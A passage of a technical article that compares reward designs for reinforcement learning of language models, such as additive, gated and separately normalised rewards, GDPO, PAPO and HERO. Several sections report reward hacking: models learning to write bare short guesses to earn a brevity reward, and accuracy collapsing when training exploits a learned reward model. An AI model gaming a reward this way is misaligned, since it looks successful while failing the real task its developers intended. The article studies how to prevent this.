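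Some of the extra length may matter little. A gated reward gives the model no reason to keep a wrong answer short, and more than 40% of the gated models' AIME answers were wrong. If most of the overlong outputs were wrong answers, they wasted computing time but didn't make correct solutions longer. The paper doesn't report the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately.

Each AIME score is based on 16 answers to each of only 30 problems, so chance could move it by up to about two points. The paper also doesn't include a model trained on correctness alone. The gated GDPO model did better than the starting model, but it may not be better than a model trained the same way without a length reward.

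A coding experiment with the same model gated the length reward from the start. GDPO's test-case pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. The team then added an ungated reward for programs that run without errors, whether or not they solve the problem. Under GDPO, this reduced the share of programs with bugs on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, but pass rates fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points across all four.

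### Removing the division instead

A simpler remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Learning When to Think* (2026) does this so that small length differences between correct answers stay small. Lee and colleagues instead keep GRPO's division in ACOER and look for rewards that are safe under it.

Liu's team tested GRPO without the division on tool calling, where a model must choose the right software function and write the call in a set format. In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76.3% of the time and GDPO 80.7%, while GRPO without the division never did. The team attributes the failure to instability, but the rewards' different scales may also explain it. Correctness could vary by six points and format by only one, so GRPO's division enlarged format differences in groups where correctness was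 similar. The model probably learned the format because of this enlargement, which is also what makes a length penalty dangerous.

### Other teams' tests of GDPO

Separate normalisation has done less well in other teams' experiments. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on seven rewards at once. GDPO's average score on four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and 1.6 points higher at 7 billion. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct answers and for staying within 8,000 tokens. The model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 53.4% before training to 51.0% with GRPO and 50.9% with GDPO.

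GDPO has no built-in priority among its rewards, which matters most when one of them is a strict requirement. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, points out that an output with a safety violation can still get a positive total advantage if it scores high enough on the other rewards.

### When brevity is much easier than correctness

A gate mattered far more in an experiment with a tighter length limit. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems and rewarded answers under 200 tokens. Before training, answers averaged 497 tokens, and only 0.3% were both correct and short. The table gives the share of test problems solved within four attempts.

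| Reward | Solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Paid only if both correct and short | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gated, with half pay for correct but long | 58.1% | 175 |

In four of the six designs, the model learned to write a bare guess in the answer box. The version that normalised each reward separately used MO-GRPO, which works like GDPO but without the batch step.

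A small model of the choice explains much of this. Suppose one strategy always gives a short answer, which is right with probability η. Another tries to solve the problem. With probability η it finds an answer that is both short and correct, and otherwise it writes a long answer that is correct with probability ρ. If brevity has weight w, their expected additive rewards are

$$J_{\text{short}} = \eta + w \qquad\qquad J_{\text{solve}} = \eta + (1-\eta)\rho + w\eta$$

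The short strategy earns more whenever w is greater than ρ. At equal weights, it therefore earns more even if solving the problem works 90% of the time and guessing works 10%. A smaller weight prevents this on easy problems but not on hard ones, where ρ may be below any weight the designer would choose. GRPO makes this worse, because the weight cancels in groups with no correct answer. Li and colleagues prove that, when brevity is easier to earn than correctness, GRPO's average update leads to the short strategy from any starting point. This holds for any reward rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives credit for earning just one, and never gives less credit for earning both. Their theorem applies to this simplified model, not to a full language model.

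Withholding the bonus from wrong answers is not enough, as the row for answers that are "both correct and short" shows. A correct long solution there scores no higher than a failure, as with an over-budget answer in *HMPO*, so the accuracy bound for gated terms guarantees nothing. The successful gate gives 0.5 for a correct long answer and 1 for a correct short one.

Li's team also rewarded negative answers to imitate a flaw in a grader, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of problems, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 4.0%. So weights that are safe for one model can fail for another. With gating, both models did at least roughly as well as when trained on correctness alone.

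On programming problems, adding a gated reward for speed barely changed the share of problems solved. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.5% within four attempts with this reward, compared with 59.3% with a reward for correctness alone and 35.0% with an additive speed reward. It also wrote more programs that were both correct and faster than the reference solution, 21.5% compared with 16.4%.

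### Keeping a signal among wrong answers

A gate discards any difference in quality between wrong outputs. Yuan, Diao and their team consider this a waste and propose a softer rule called PAPO. It calculates a correctness advantage A_c and a quality advantage A_q separately, then combines them as

$$A = \begin{cases} A_c + \alpha A_q & \text{if their signs agree} \\[4pt] A_c\left[1-\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha\,|A_q|}{|A_c|}\right)\right] & \text{if they conflict} \end{cases}$$

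The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so a conflicting quality term can shrink but not reverse the correctness advantage. With α = 1, an output with +1 for correctness and −2 for length gets about +0.04, whereas simple addition would give −1. PAPO then normalises the results within the group, which can change an advantage's sign but keeps correct outputs above wrong ones.

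In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, PAPO raised average accuracy to 59.9%, and 87.6% of its answers stayed within the limit, compared with 81.2% under GRPO. Much of the accuracy gain comes from small tests with one answer per problem. On AIME 2024, for example, PAPO scored 70.0% and GRPO scored 46.7%, a difference of seven problems.

PAPO has a weakness in groups where every attempt gets the same correctness score. Every correctness advantage is then zero, so the formula uses only the quality term, and the final normalisation cancels that term's weight, α. If every attempt fails, a length reward again favours the shortest failures at full strength, unless training discards such groups. A gate gives no signal in all-failure groups, which is safer when the secondary term rewards brevity.

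In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) adjust the reward weights during training. They increase the weight of rewards that lag, fluctuate or stop improving, and lower it for those the model has already maximised. This should reduce the influence of an easy length reward, but adjusting weights by progress doesn't guarantee that correctness comes first.

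Other designs penalise bad steps within an attempt. *RLVP* (2026) advises keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and never training on a penalty alone. When agents were trained only on the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing.

### HERO: ranking within the verifier's verdicts

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, had a different reason to rank rejected answers: some of them were correct. On problems with awkward answer formats, one standard answer-matching program recognised only 38.6% of correct answers, although 96.1% of the answers it accepted were correct. A learned reward model with a low threshold recognised 91.7% of correct answers, but only 67.7% of the answers it accepted were correct.

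Their method, HERO, lets the verifier divide the outputs into accepted and rejected, and uses the learned score only to rank outputs within each set. Let s be the learned score, rescaled so that the lowest in the set is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the verifier rejects the output} \\ 1-\beta+2\beta s & \text{if it accepts the output} \end{cases}$$

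With α = β = 0.05, rejected outputs earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones earn between 0.95 and 1.05. Even a rejected output that the reward model scores highly therefore earns at least 0.9 less than any accepted one.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems whose answers a program could check. They tested it on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two that needed GPT-4o to judge the answers.

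| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Simply adding the two rewards, with three different weights, gave scores of 55.9% to 58.7% on the easily checked benchmarks. HERO scored 62.0% on them, and a reward model ten times as large raised that only to 62.8%. In a separate test on hard-to-check problems, training on the reward model alone raised the average score from that reward model from under 5 to over 30 in 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to under 20% between steps 50 and 100, and then to nearly zero.

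Most of HERO's gain came from ranking the rejected answers. Ranking only those raised accuracy on the easily checked benchmarks from 59.4% to 61.4%, whereas ranking only the accepted ones raised it to 60.3%. When every answer in a group fails the check, GRPO enlarges HERO's small score differences, just as it enlarges those from a length penalty. This can help with HERO because a high score may mark an answer that was nearly correct or that the verifier wrongly rejected, whereas the shortness of an answer usually indicates neither.

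HERO multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a factor that is larger when the learned scores vary more. This should have no effect under ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so cancels any common factor. Tao and colleagues report that the step added 1.2 points on the easily checked benchmarks. Either they trained without the division, or the gain came from something else, such as chance.

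The benefit would probably be smaller for formal proofs, since Lean rarely rejects a valid proof. The formula for accepted outputs could still rank Lean-approved proofs by readability if the learned grader can measure readability.

### What laboratories chose, and why

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for R1-Zero partly because of the hacking risk and partly because, according to its 2025 report, retraining a learned reward model would have taken extra resources and complicated the training process. So even a learned reward model that resisted hacking might not have been worth using.

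For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency term directly to the correctness reward. The term rewarded the share of words in the target language. The company's tests showed that it slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people found the text easier to read. According to Liu's team, a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, combined rule-based correctness rewards with a length penalty and a language term, and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

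Other choices were made to improve training. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used verifiers for mathematics and for precise instructions. They tried adding a reward model's scores but got better results without them. Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) that a length penalty slowed the early phase of training, so it switched the penalty on only later. In a separate stage, the company trained an already trained model further, with the penalty and a lower length limit, to make a version that gave shorter answers.

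Reports from 2026 show no single standard. Yuan and colleagues cite Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as an example of gating. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, trained on two rewards mixed 9 to 1. The larger share comes from a language model that grades each prediction on five criteria, and the smaller from a program that checks it. The developers included the program as an "objective anchor" against reward hacking. If 9 to 1 is the ratio of the weights, a prediction that fails the check can make up for it by scoring only about 0.6 points higher on the language model's five-point scale. But open-ended predictions have no exact test of correctness, so a strict gate might reject many good ones.

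These reports are better evidence of which reward designs are practical than of which work best, because the laboratories changed many things at once and rarely published comparisons that varied only the reward design.

### The designs compared

The table assumes a reliable verifier. The threshold design, used in DLER, gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and within a fixed limit, and 0 otherwise.

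| Design | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Binary correctness only | Correctness, with nothing to trade against it | Control over quality, and any signal from uniform groups |
| Additive | A signal about quality in every group | Correctness, wherever quality is easier to earn |
| Gated | A higher reward for any correct output than for any wrong one | Differences between wrong outputs, and often some brevity |
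| Threshold | Freedom to use any length below the limit | Problems whose solutions need more than the limit |
| Separately normalised | The effect of the weights in uniform groups | A guaranteed order, since a rare fault can outweigh correctness |
| Second training stage | What the model learned about correctness before the quality term began | Extra training, and possibly some accuracy in the second stage |
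| Selection after training | The trained model, which doesn't change | Extra computing time for every task |

Several of these designs can be combined. Liu's team got its best AIME results by gating the length reward and normalising it separately. A gate can also include a threshold, as in the version by Li, Woo and their team that gives half the reward for a correct answer over the limit.

The second stage can train a separate model, as in *ProofOptimizer*, or the same one, as Moonshot did. If both stages train the same model, the second needs its own safeguard for correctness, because the quality term can undo the correctness gains from the first.

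Selecting among finished proofs requires no quality term in training. The model writes several proofs, Lean discards the invalid ones, and a program picks the shortest or fastest of the rest. This works only if the model sometimes writes the kind of proof the designer wants. If 5% of its attempts are both valid and short, 16 attempts include at least one such proof 56% of the time, and 64 attempts 96% of the time. A designer who needs a short proof for every theorem may therefore use less compute by training for brevity once, while someone who needs only a few polished proofs can run the extra attempts.
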